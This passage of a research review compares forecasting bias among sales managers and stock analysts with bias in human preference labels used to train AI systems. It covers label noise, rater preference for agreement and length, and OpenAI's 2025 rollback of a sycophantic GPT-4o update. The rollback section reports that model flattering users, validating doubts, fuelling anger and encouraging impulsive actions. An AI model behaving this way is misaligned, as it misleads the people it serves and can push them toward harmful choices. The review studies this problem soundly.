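About two-thirds of the extra profit came from the tenth of products with the highest gross margin, meaning units sold multiplied by the profit on each unit. Overrides reduced profit in three of the four tenths with the lowest margins. Kesavan and colleagues interpret the margin as a measure of motivation, since merchants have more reason to take care over products that earn more. Overrides also lowered the mean squared error for the half of products with higher margins, but made no statistically significant difference to it for the other half.

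An earlier experiment at a car parts retailer had the opposite overall result. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, merchants who overrode a data-driven decision tool reduced profit by 5.77%. They raised profit on products whose sales were still growing but lowered it on mature and declining ones. Accuracy in the later experiment followed a similar pattern, as overrides cut the mean squared error by more than half on growing products but barely changed it on established ones. Past sales are probably a poorer guide to a growing product, so a merchant's knowledge can help more.

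### Incentives to forecast too high or too low

Whether a manager benefits from a high or low forecast depends on how the company uses it. If the factory produces what the manager predicts, a high forecast secures stock. *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm* (Scheele, 2017) describes a drug company, called PharmaCo in the paper, that worked this way. Its product managers wrote the demand forecasts and earned bonuses for revenue and market share, but not for accurate forecasting. They could run out of a product and lose sales if they forecast too little, while other departments had to deal with the surplus if they forecast too much. A colleague who managed demand told Scheele that the product managers "always plan with buffers in their forecasts."

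The buffers were moderate. For four products that Scheele uses as examples, forecasts exceeded demand by an average of 16.2% over 48 months but still rose and fell with demand. In a simple economic model, sales staff who care only about their pay and face no penalty for exaggerating have no reason to send an honest signal, so the production department should ignore their forecasts. Scheele attributes the difference between this prediction and the actual forecasts partly to people's reluctance to lie. Forecasts can therefore contain both a deliberate bias and useful information about demand.

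Promotions give marketing departments another reason to forecast high, because empty shelves would waste the campaign. Sales departments may prefer a low forecast if the company turns it into a quota, because a low quota is easier to beat. Rotterdam School of Management (2016) describes research by Stefanie Protzner in which departments produced very different forecasts from the same information. Sales departments tended to forecast low, which improved their chances of a bonus, while marketing departments tended to forecast high to keep products available.

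Surveys confirm that these pressures are widespread but differ on their direction. Fildes and colleagues cite a US survey from 1994 in which 70.4% of respondents preferred to forecast too low, and a British survey that found no preference. In another study, 92% of forecasters at a multinational thought that office politics influenced their forecasts, but the researcher didn't explore in which direction. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a 2007 survey in which 63.9% of forecasters considered it more costly to forecast too low than too high. Forecasters may also act differently at work from how they answer a survey, so a company has to examine its own forecasts to find out whether they tend to be too high or too low.

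### Separating incentives from honest optimism

Managers may raise a forecast to secure stock or because they sincerely expect a promotion to succeed, and the forecast they enter can be the same either way. Fildes and Goodwin favour optimism as the explanation for the manufacturers' raised forecasts, and suggest that forecasters absorb the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing when they estimate the effect of a promotion or price cut. All the forecasters Fildes and colleagues interviewed said that accuracy was a goal. However, the drug company in that study preferred to forecast too high, so optimism may not fully explain the raised forecasts even in that study.

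Unlike company records, an experiment lets researchers control people's incentives. Pennings, van Dalen and Rook (2018), in *Coordinating judgmental forecasting*, assigned participants to departmental roles in a simulated company. The roles alone produced an intentional bias of 8% of the forecast, and adding incentives specific to each role raised it to 14%. If employees behave in the same way, a company that removed the bonuses would still have more than half of the bias, because people would continue to favour their department's interests.

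In one European country, PharmaCo gave product managers a target for forecast accuracy, worth about 0.7% of their salary (6% of a bonus that was 12% of salary). The share of forecasts above actual demand, which should be about 50% without bias, fell from 68.6% to 55.4% for consumer products and from 58.0% to 52.6% for prescription medicines. Average accuracy, which PharmaCo measured as 100% minus the absolute percentage error, rose from 55.2% to 62.6% for consumer products but only from 71.0% to 72.2% for prescription medicines.

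The managers' bias fell although the company rewarded them only for accuracy, which suggests that at least some of the bias had come from their priorities rather than from an inability to predict demand. Money may not have been the main reason it fell. The share of inflated forecasts had already fallen during the planning period, before the target took effect, and the head of product management thought the most important change was that managers now had to discuss their results with their boss. The pilot also had no comparison group, so other events in that country may have contributed.

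According to SF Magazine, a manufacturer of agricultural chemicals tried to make its forecasts more transparent. It asked sales managers to list the predictable part of demand separately from sales that depended on events such as bad weather or a competitor's decision, and to state how likely each event was. This could reduce honest mistakes by dividing a difficult judgment into simpler ones, and it could discourage deliberate exaggeration by showing production planners the reasons for a high figure. The upward bias declined overall, but not for products that lacked sufficient production resources. Sales managers had the strongest incentive to exaggerate demand for those products because they were competing for a limited supply.

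The manufacturers' figures in the table above offer a rough way to separate an upward lean from overreaction. If planners only overreacted, and did so equally to good and bad news, their raised forecasts would be too high and their lowered forecasts too low by the same amount. If they only leaned upwards, both would be too high. The raised forecasts were 9.4% too high at the median and the lowered ones were 2.2% too low, which fits an overreaction of about 6% combined with an upward lean of just under 4%. Planners also made larger changes when raising forecasts (a median of 20.2% of the baseline) than when lowering them (13.8%). If overreaction grows in proportion to the size of the change, the estimated lean falls to about 2.5%. Either optimism or self-interest could produce a lean of this size.

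## Evidence from stock analysts and why their bias can buy accuracy

The sales manager would be more accurate without her bias, but a stock analyst's bias may have a benefit. Analysts, many of whom work for brokerage firms, forecast listed companies' earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). An optimistic forecast can please a company's managers, who may then tell the analyst more about the business. An analyst who stopped being optimistic might therefore lose information and become less accurate.

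Analysts write their own forecasts rather than adjusting a baseline, so researchers compare those forecasts with what a statistical model would have predicted at the time.

### Accuracy at different horizons

Studies from the 1970s and 1980s concluded that analysts predict earnings better than time-series models, which extrapolate from past earnings alone. Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues review these studies in *A re-examination of analysts' superiority over time-series forecasts of annual earnings* (2010) and call the differences modest. In one of the largest studies, Fried and Givoly examined forecasts for 424 companies, made about eight months before the end of the financial year. Analysts' average error was 16.4%, compared with 20.3% for a random walk, which predicts the same earnings as last year. Collins and Hopwood used a slightly longer horizon and found average errors of 31.7% for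 analysts and 32.9% for the best time-series model.

These studies mostly covered large, stable companies, partly because the more complex models needed 10 to 20 years of past earnings. Bradshaw and colleagues used the random walk, which needs only one year, so they could include younger and smaller companies. Their data ran from 1983 to 2008. The table gives the random walk's average absolute error minus the analysts', so a positive number means analysts were more accurate.

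| Months before the earnings announcement | Analysts' advantage, in cents per $100 of share price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 282 |
| 11 | 35 |
| 21 | 3 |
| 23 | −14 |
| 24 | 66 |
| 35 | −41 |

The analysts' advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens, but it jumps back up at 24 months because the random walk then uses an annual figure one year older than at 23 months, while analysts have seen nearly a year of news since that figure. Much of their advantage therefore comes from fresher data. When Bradshaw and colleagues updated the random walk every quarter, the largest advantage fell from 282 cents to 62.

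The last two rows rely on three-year forecasts that the researchers constructed from analysts' two-year forecasts and long-term growth rates. When analysts had forecast the third year explicitly, they beat the random walk throughout that year, by between 20 and 54 cents. They did worst on small and new companies. At 23 months, the random walk beat them by nearly $1.50 per $100 of share price for small companies and by 56 cents for companies in their first year in the database.

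The median random walk forecast was too low because the model assumes no growth, and the median analyst forecast was too high by a similar amount. Analysts resemble the manufacturers' planners, who also replaced a baseline that was too low with forecasts that were too high.

In the published version of the study, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) added a third forecast, a simple extrapolation of what analysts expect for the coming year. For earnings two and three years ahead, it was more accurate than both the random walk and the analysts' own long-range forecasts. Analysts apparently know useful things about next year but lose some of that advantage when they forecast later years themselves.

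### Optimism at different horizons

Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, measured analysts' bias in US data from 1986 to 2019. They also trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts companies into groups and predicts the average earnings of each group. The forest's inputs included past earnings, share prices, 67 financial ratios, economic statistics and the analysts' own forecasts.

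The last column of the table shows what the analysts' MSE would have been if someone had known their average bias at each horizon and subtracted it from every forecast.

| Horizon | Analysts' bias, in dollars per share | Bias as a share of average earnings | Analysts' MSE | Random forest's MSE | Analysts' MSE without their average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | +0.028 | 10% | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.080 |
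| 2 quarters | +0.053 | 16% | 0.102 | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| 3 quarters | +0.072 | 21% | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | +0.154 | 13% | 0.686 | 0.670 | 0.662 |
| 2 years | +0.384 | 28% | 2.009 | 1.897 | 1.862 |

Analysts were too optimistic at every horizon, and more so at longer ones, though the dollar amounts in the annual rows are larger partly because they cover a whole year's earnings. Squared bias makes up only 7% of the analysts' MSE at two years and about 1% at one quarter.

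For one- and two-year forecasts, subtracting the analysts' average bias would have been enough to beat the random forest. But that correction uses hindsight, and the bias varied over time, rising sharply during the internet bubble around 2000 and again in the financial crisis.

Analysts' forecasts were optimistic but still had a lower mean squared error than the linear models that van Binsbergen and colleagues tested. The forecasts also contained information that the other data lacked, and they were the random forest's most important input, with about 20% of the total importance, ahead of past earnings at 15%.

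The comparison with models is in dispute. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, argue that the random forest had look-ahead bias, meaning that it used information from after the forecast date. Once they removed that information, the large trading profits in the original study disappeared, and linear models were as accurate as the forest. The forest's MSE in the table may therefore be too low. The estimate of the analysts' bias doesn't depend on any model, since it comes from comparing their forecasts with the earnings companies announced.

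### Lim's model of rational optimism

Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, showed how an analyst who wants the smallest possible squared error might still choose to be optimistic. In simplified form, let b be the bias that the analyst chooses and σ²(b) the variance of the resulting errors. The variance falls as b rises, because managers share more with analysts who flatter them. The analyst minimises

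MSE(b) = b² + σ²(b)

An unbiased analyst can always do better by adding a little optimism. A bias of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the MSE, while the variance starts to fall in proportion to the bias. As b grows, each further step costs more, and the analyst should stop when the next step would add as much squared bias as it removes variance. The slope of b² is 2b, so the best bias satisfies

2b = −(slope of σ² at b)

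The slope of σ² is negative, which makes the best b positive.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose σ²(b) = 100 − 8b. The slope is −8, so the best bias is 4.

| Bias b | b² | Variance | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| 4 | 16 | 68 | 84 |
| 6 | 36 | 52 | 88 |
| 8 | 64 | 36 | 100 |

Any bias between 0 and 8 gives a lower MSE than an unbiased forecast. The variance can't keep falling at the same rate for much larger biases, because it would reach zero at a bias of 12.5. If each unit of optimism removed k units of variance instead of 8, the best bias would be k/2 and the MSE would fall by k²/4. Analysts should therefore be most optimistic where managers' information improves their forecasts most.

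In the model, an investor who knows that b is 4 can subtract it from the forecast and get an MSE of 68, which the analyst could not have reached by being candid. But if a regulator or employer forced the analyst to publish unbiased forecasts, managers would stop talking and the MSE would return to 100. The sales manager, by contrast, could drop her bias and keep her knowledge of promotions, because that knowledge doesn't depend on the bias.

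Lim tested the model on individual analysts' forecasts. The model predicts that optimism will vary with the characteristics of the analyst and the company, and the data were consistent with this. The support is indirect, because differences in optimism don't show how much analysts learn from managers in return.

Mest and Plummer (2003), in *Analysts' Rationality and Forecast Bias*, tested more closely whether analysts use optimistic forecasts to flatter managers. They reasoned that managers care more about earnings forecasts than sales forecasts, so analysts gain less by flattering them about sales. As predicted, analysts were more optimistic about earnings. Depending on how bias is measured, part of such a gap could come from arithmetic rather than flattery. If a company has sales of $100 million and fixed costs of $90 million, an analyst who honestly overestimates sales by 2% will overestimate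 profit by 20%.

Other evidence fits Lim's model less well. Ye (2025), in *Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?*, studied forecasts up to a year ahead in 47 stock markets and found that analysts in less transparent markets consistently underestimated earnings. Managers' private information should be especially valuable there, so a simple version of the model would predict more optimism.

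One possible reason is that managers don't always want a high forecast. Van Binsbergen and colleagues describe earlier research by Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki in which analysts start high, then gradually lower their forecasts until the company can beat them when it announces its earnings. Close to the announcement, managers may therefore prefer a low forecast. Ke and Yu (2006) note that studies differ on what form the bias takes, and that researchers did not understand well why analysts want to please managers.

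### Other explanations for the optimism

Brokerage firms have commercial reasons to publish high forecasts. They earn commissions when clients trade, and their investment banks earn fees when companies sell new shares. An analyst who is optimistic for these reasons gains no extra information, so a bias of b adds b² to the MSE without changing the variance.

Mest and Plummer's result can't rule out the commercial explanation, because a company that is about to sell shares also cares more about its earnings forecast than its sales forecast. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that the fifth of companies with the most optimistic forecasts increased their share count by about 6 percentage points more per year than the fifth with the least optimistic. They interpret this as managers taking advantage of forecasts they know are too optimistic. But the same correlation could appear if brokers made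 optimistic forecasts to win the business of selling those shares. To separate the commercial explanation from Lim's, a researcher would have to test whether analysts' errors also vary less when the analysts become more optimistic.

Selective coverage could make forecasts too high on average even if every analyst were honest. Suppose a company will earn $1.00 a share and five analysts expect $0.80, $0.90, $1.00, $1.10 and $1.20. If the two most pessimistic decide not to publish, the average published forecast is $1.10. In support of this, Van Binsbergen and colleagues cite Scherbina's finding that companies were more likely to report disappointing earnings when more analysts had stopped revising their forecasts. But selective coverage doesn't as easily explain why analysts would be more optimistic about a company's earnings than about its sales.

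Analysts may also sincerely expect too much, perhaps because they choose to follow companies they admire. Markov and Tan (2005), in *Separating the Effects of Asymmetric Incentives and Inefficient Use of Information*, tried to distinguish sincere mistakes from the effects of incentives. An analyst who loses more from an error in one direction than from an equal error in the other will deliberately lean in the safer direction, but should still use all the available information to decide how far. Markov and Tan found that analysts had these lopsided incentives and also neglected information in past earnings and past forecast errors, so incentives and mistakes both seem to contribute.

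The bias may also result from how analysts measure success. A forecaster who wants the smallest absolute error should predict the median, as the example of the product with one promotion month showed. If a company makes a steady profit in most years and a large loss in a few, its median earnings are above its average, so an analyst who forecasts the median appears optimistic. *Are analysts' loss functions asymmetric?* proposes a way to distinguish this explanation from lopsided incentives, which produce a bias even when earnings are symmetric. Forecasting the median produces one only when earnings are skewed.

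### Bias from statistical shrinkage

Bias can also make forecasts more accurate when the forecaster has no one to please. Suppose a new product will add 10 cents to a company's earnings per share. An analyst estimates the effect from very little data. The estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 10 cents, so their MSE is 100. If the analyst halves every estimate, the bias becomes −5 and the standard deviation falls to 5, so the MSE falls to 25 + 25 = 50. Statisticians call this shrinkage or regularisation, and many machine learning methods do it automatically.

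Frank, Gao and Yang (2025), in *Behavioral Machine Learning?*, argue that researchers have mistaken shrinkage for psychological bias. A standard test for such bias relates a forecaster's errors to their latest revisions. The forecaster has underreacted to the news if earnings tend to exceed the new forecast after an upward revision and fall short of it after a downward one. The opposite pattern indicates overreaction. Frank and colleagues found that machine learning forecasts also fail this test, although the programs have no emotions or careers that could bias them.

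In their model, a company has an underlying earning power that changes slowly, and the forecaster sees it through noise. If the noise in one period is unrelated to the noise in the next, the test result has the same sign as

(1 − ρ²)λ − ρ²ν

where ρ is the persistence of earning power, λ is the strength of the shrinkage and ν is the variance of the noise. A positive result means underreaction. Shrinkage pushes the result up because the forecaster responds too little to real changes, and noise pushes it down because the forecaster also responds to changes that aren't real. With a persistence of 0.8, the forecaster appears to underreact only if λ is more than about 1.8 times ν.

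Frank and colleagues tested the explanation in three ways:

- **Changing the shrinkage.** When they increased the shrinkage in machine learning models, the test result rose, as the formula predicts.
- **Comparing companies.** Young companies and those that spend heavily on research should have noisier signals. Forecasts for them showed more overreaction, whether people or machines had made them.
- **Comparing analysts.** Free software made these methods easy to use from about 2013. The 173 analysts with technical degrees then moved sharply towards overreaction, while the other 685 changed only modestly.

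The third result doesn't fit the model well. In the model, more shrinkage alone moves forecasts towards underreaction, so the technical analysts must have changed something else, perhaps by using noisier data. The model's forecaster also uses only the latest signal. Combining it with earlier signals could improve the forecasts, so some of the failures occur because the forecaster ignored available information.

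Shrinkage also doesn't explain why analysts are too optimistic on average. A model that pulls forecasts towards the average makes the highest ones too low and the lowest ones too high, and these errors largely cancel. Van Binsbergen and colleagues' random forest had an average error statistically indistinguishable from zero at every horizon. Shrinkage can still explain errors that depend on the size or direction of the forecast, like those in a regression test.

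### Why investors may prefer a consistent bias

Suppose one analyst's forecasts are always exactly 5 cents too low, while another's are right on average but have errors with a standard deviation of 3 cents. The first analyst has a mean squared error of 25 and the second has one of 9, but an investor who knows the first analyst's bias can add 5 cents to each forecast and remove the error entirely.

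Hilary and Hsu (2013), in *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, found that investors seem to reward consistent errors. Analysts whose errors were more consistent had a greater effect on share prices, and consistency mattered more than accuracy. These analysts were also less likely to be demoted and more likely to win "All Star" status. Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Management Forecast Consistency*, found a similar effect for managers' published forecasts about their own companies, even after controlling for accuracy.

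According to Hilary and Hsu, analysts deliberately forecast too low to become more consistent, even though this makes their published forecasts less accurate. In Lim's model, by contrast, analysts accept a bias only if it lowers their total error. Hilary and Hsu's finding also runs in the opposite direction from van Binsbergen and colleagues' data, in which analysts are too optimistic on average. Both findings could hold if managers prefer high forecasts early on and forecasts they can beat near the announcement, but that is a conjecture.

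A consistent bias is harmless only to people who know about it. Hilary and Hsu found that consistency benefited analysts more, and accuracy less, where large institutions owned more of the shares. These investors have the staff and records to work out an analyst's habits. A small investor who takes forecasts at face value would do better with the more accurate analyst than with the more consistent one. Likewise, a reward model that learns from raters' labels without any correction would do better with the more accurate rater.

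### What machine learning adds to the analysts' forecasts

Recent comparisons of analysts with machine learning seem to conflict. Frank and colleagues found that machine learning had a 7% lower mean squared error than analysts from 1986 to 2019, but that analysts were more accurate after 2013. Ye found that for forecasts up to a year ahead, machines have been catching up with analysts but haven't overtaken them.

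Campbell, Ham and colleagues offer a reason for the disagreement in *Expectations Matter*, a study of how researchers build these models. They tested 3,024 versions, using the combinations of methods and settings from earlier studies, and 80% failed to beat analysts. They included every combination, good or bad, so this figure doesn't mean that a competent forecaster has only a one-in-five chance of beating analysts.

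Ham (2024), in *Topics in Financial Forecasting Through Machine Learning*, gives details from an earlier draft, in which the failure rate was nearly 90%. The most important choice was to train the model to minimise absolute rather than squared errors, which improved average accuracy by 6.3% of the share price, roughly as much as a typical company earns in a year. Squared errors give a few extreme results too much influence. The second most important choice was to tune the model so that it always predicted later data from earlier data. The study ranked models by absolute error, which could favour models trained on the same measure, but Ham reports that the same choices came out best when he and his co-authors ranked the models by squared error.

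The best model also didn't forecast earnings from scratch. It started with the analysts' forecast and predicted how wrong it would be, so the usual roles were reversed and the machine adjusted a human baseline. *Expectations Matter* attributes its success to correcting predictable analyst bias, which depended largely on the analysts' previous errors, the level of their forecast and the share price. Some of these relationships were nonlinear, so subtracting a constant or fitting a straight line would have missed part of the bias. Without an analyst's forecast to work from, the machine "does not perform as well as a human", Lu, one of the researchers, told the Terry College of Business for *Can AI beat your analyst?*

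The improvement was small for most companies but larger for small companies and for forecasts two years ahead, where analysts are weakest. Lu suggests that the only analyst covering a company has no colleagues' forecasts to check against, so personal biases can affect the forecast more. The machine's lead has narrowed in recent years but is still substantial for small companies.

Investors appear to make much of the same correction. *Expectations Matter* found that share prices reflected expectations close to the best machine forecast, but took up to nine months to adjust fully for the analysts' predictable errors.

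Even so, Ham compared machine forecasts with and without the analysts' information and found that it had become slightly more useful over time. It helped most with small companies and those with complex or opaque accounts. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2021) reached a similar conclusion about predicting share returns. An AI analyst beat most human ones, but people did better on companies in financial distress or with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands. Combining the two substantially reduced extreme errors.

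Ye's study includes a natural experiment in which analysts had less reason to gather information. In 2018, the European Union's MiFID II reform required fund managers to pay for research separately from trading commissions. Analysts' pay and coverage fell sharply, and so did their advantage over machines. This supports one part of Lim's argument, that analysts owe some of their accuracy to information that takes effort to obtain, but it doesn't show that they have to be optimistic to obtain it.

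## Whether raters of AI outputs show the same pattern

An AI rater, like the sales manager, looks at something a computer produced and adds a judgment the computer could not have made. But raters work under different conditions from managers and analysts.

| | Sales managers | Stock analysts | AI raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they know that the model doesn't | Promotions, new customers and other events that past sales can't reflect | What company managers tell them, and how to read complex accounts | Whether an answer seems clear, useful and appropriate to a person |
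| Who pays them, and for what | Their employer, sometimes with a bonus for revenue or market share | Often a brokerage firm, which earns money from trading and share sales | An AI developer or its contractor, for completed work that passes quality checks |
| Whether an outcome corrects them | Yes, when sales figures arrive | Yes, when the company announces its earnings | Rarely, except where someone can check the answer |
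| How others pool their judgments | Departments may meet to agree on one figure | Investors compare or average several forecasts | A reward model learns from all the labels together |

Raters differ most from forecasters in their financial incentives. A product manager with a revenue bonus gains from a high forecast, and an analyst may gain a company's goodwill, but most raters gain nothing when a particular answer wins. They could still be biased, because forecasters can lean one way without a bonus. In the simulated company, people who only played a departmental role biased their forecasts by 8%. Raters could also share a preference for confident or friendly answers. The closest match to the sales manager may be an ordinary user who clicks "thumbs up", since she is judging an answer to her own question and may enjoy hearing that she was right.

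The comparison also fails because many preference labels, unlike forecasts, have no later outcome to check them against, so raters have less reason to correct a bias. Code is an exception, since a programmer can run the code a rater preferred. PharmaCo's managers inflated fewer forecasts once they had to discuss the results with their boss, and most raters never have such a discussion.

Finally, a rater who chooses between two responses has no baseline to adjust, so a researcher looking for the same pattern has to supply a baseline for comparison, such as the AI system before it learned from human feedback.

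### Evidence that human feedback helps

InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3, which is evidence that human raters reduce average error. The crowdworkers who chose between pairs of responses for HH-RLHF, an open dataset from the AI company Anthropic, also tended to choose the more truthful response. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then estimated how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices with the others held constant.

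Developers also measure improvement by how often judges prefer the trained system's answers, but this is weaker evidence. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a model using a reward model that had learned from human comparisons made for WebGPT, a question-answering project at OpenAI. AI judges that simulate human preferences chose the trained model's answers over the original model's 58% of the time. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length, the resulting model won 56% of the time. Most of the apparent gain therefore didn't require the raters' knowledge of quality. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may themselves have favoured longer answers.

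### How noisy the labels are

Raters can disagree with the true value for several reasons. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) writes the error in a label as a sum of three parts:

error = difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the rater + situational noise

The bias that matters for training is the part of the second term that the whole group of raters shares.

One way to measure the noise is to ask people the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. If people go against their settled preference one time in five, independently each time, two judgments will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, which matches this result. One in five is a rough estimate, because the sample is small and participants could also answer "about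 the same". Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where a participant had called one response much better.

Noise estimates for whole datasets vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that a model's predictions suggest are wrong.

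| Dataset | Who made the labels, according to Pan and colleagues | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

A flag means that a label contradicts a model's prediction, but the label may still be correct. The program may flag a well-informed rater who disagrees with the majority. It may also miss an error that most raters share, because a model trained on their labels will make the same error. A dataset with few flags could therefore still have a large skew.

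The 39% figure for HH-RLHF is probably too high as an estimate of random mistakes. If raters had reversed that share of labels at random, even a model that predicted every true preference correctly would match only 61% of the recorded labels. Yet the 23 features in Sharma and colleagues' analysis predicted 71.3% of choices in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Pan and colleagues also treat each response separately rather than as part of a pair, so the better of two poor responses might look mislabelled even though the rater chose correctly.

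Some of the raters' inconsistency may push ratings in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data. This changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is "systematic and directionally biased". But removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes, and the inconsistent raters may have held different views from the rest.

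Consistent raters can be biased too. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Each could pass a consistency check by giving the same answers every time. If most of a developer's raters shared one interpretation, the labels would be skewed towards it.

### Agreement with the user

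Sharma and colleagues' analysis of HH-RLHF is the best-known early evidence that raters favour agreement. With other features held constant, crowdworkers were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement was consistently among the strongest predictors, but not always the top one.

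The researchers also showed crowdworkers pairs of responses to 266 common misconceptions. In each pair, one response corrected the user and explained why, while the other convincingly agreed. Five people judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. This was a demanding test, because the researchers had picked each flattering response from 4,096 attempts and didn't let the crowdworkers look anything up. The crowdworkers also didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes may reflect persuasive writing more than a wish to hear agreement.

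Agreeing with a user is only a fault when the user is wrong or the matter is uncertain. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore judged the user's claim as well as the response. They used an AI grader, which had matched human verdicts on inappropriate agreement about 92% of the time in tests, to examine three datasets:

- **HH-RLHF**, in which crowdworkers chose as if they had written the request themselves.
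- **Chatbot Arena**, a website where users vote on two models' answers to their own questions.
- **Community Alignment**, in which people from five countries each chose among four responses.

The table shows how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
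|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was justified, because people chose responses that confirmed valid claims. The most worrying result is in the last row, which covers invalid claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred agreement with these claims, while Community Alignment raters slightly preferred disagreement. This fits the idea that people favour agreement most when the answer concerns them personally. Chatbot Arena voters' preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF the preference fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

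The datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them, so the personal stake may not explain the gap. Unlike the 2023 analysis, these figures don't hold other features constant. If stronger models write answers that are both better and more agreeable, voters could be choosing those answers for their quality. More broadly, Shapira and colleagues point out that most evidence linking human feedback to sycophantic AI systems is observational.

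### Length and style

Singhal and colleagues calculated that always picking the longer response would match 56% to 63% of the labels in three open datasets. Researchers often describe this range as how often people choose the longer response. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites it as evidence that preference data contain a bias toward longer responses before training amplifies it.

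Only the lowest figure, 55.7% for WebGPT, comes from people hired to compare answers. The 59.6% comes from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of technical question-and-answer websites. The 63.1% comes from RLCD, a dataset whose creators prompted a model to write a better and a worse response and labelled them accordingly, so no person chose between them.

A longer answer can also be more informative, so preferring it more than half the time isn't necessarily a bias. To separate style from content, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one trait (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of reward models and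 AI judges.

People generally didn't favour these traits. On average, having more of a trait correlated at −0.12 with winning the human vote, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's preference. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. People did favour lists, however. Reward models scored the list higher in 89.5% of pairs and differed from the human majority in only about 15%, so people must have preferred the list in roughly three-quarters of pairs or more.

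These results are hard to explain if raters simply like flattery and padding and pass that preference on. But the rewrites exaggerated each trait, and someone who dislikes a gushing answer might still prefer a mildly agreeable one. The relationship between a trait and people's preferences may therefore not be linear.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 examples of the reward models' training data. When only one response used a list or similar structure, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They describe these preferences as human choices, but the data came from several datasets, and people didn't make all of the labels.

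The next table puts the results on one scale. For agreement, it gives the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the more agreeable response won. A share of 50% would mean the trait was unrelated to the choice.

| Trait of the preferred response | Source of the labels | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | HH-RLHF crowdworkers | 58.8% |
| More agreeable | Chatbot Arena users | 58.9% |
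| More agreeable | Community Alignment raters | 52.5% |
| Longer | WebGPT raters | 55.7% |
| Longer | Stack Exchange votes | 59.6% |
| Longer | RLCD's automatic labels | 63.1% |
| More structured | Mixed human and automatic labels | 65.5% |
| More jargon | Mixed human and automatic labels | 54.4% |

Every share is above 50%, but none measures bias. If the longer response is better in 56% of WebGPT pairs, raters who chose it 55.7% of the time have almost no bias towards length. If it is better in only half, they favour length by nearly 6 percentage points.

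### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

The clearest public case of feedback pushing an AI system towards agreement involves users rather than paid raters. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

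The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable responses. The company believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI didn't catch the problem in its tests before the release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the positive results, which it later called "the wrong call".

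This resembles the case of a manager whose forecasts look better on the company's chosen measure while becoming more biased. Here, however, the measure was partly users' approval, which can rise because of the bias itself. It is also unclear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and it blames the combination.

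### Incentives that could push raters one way

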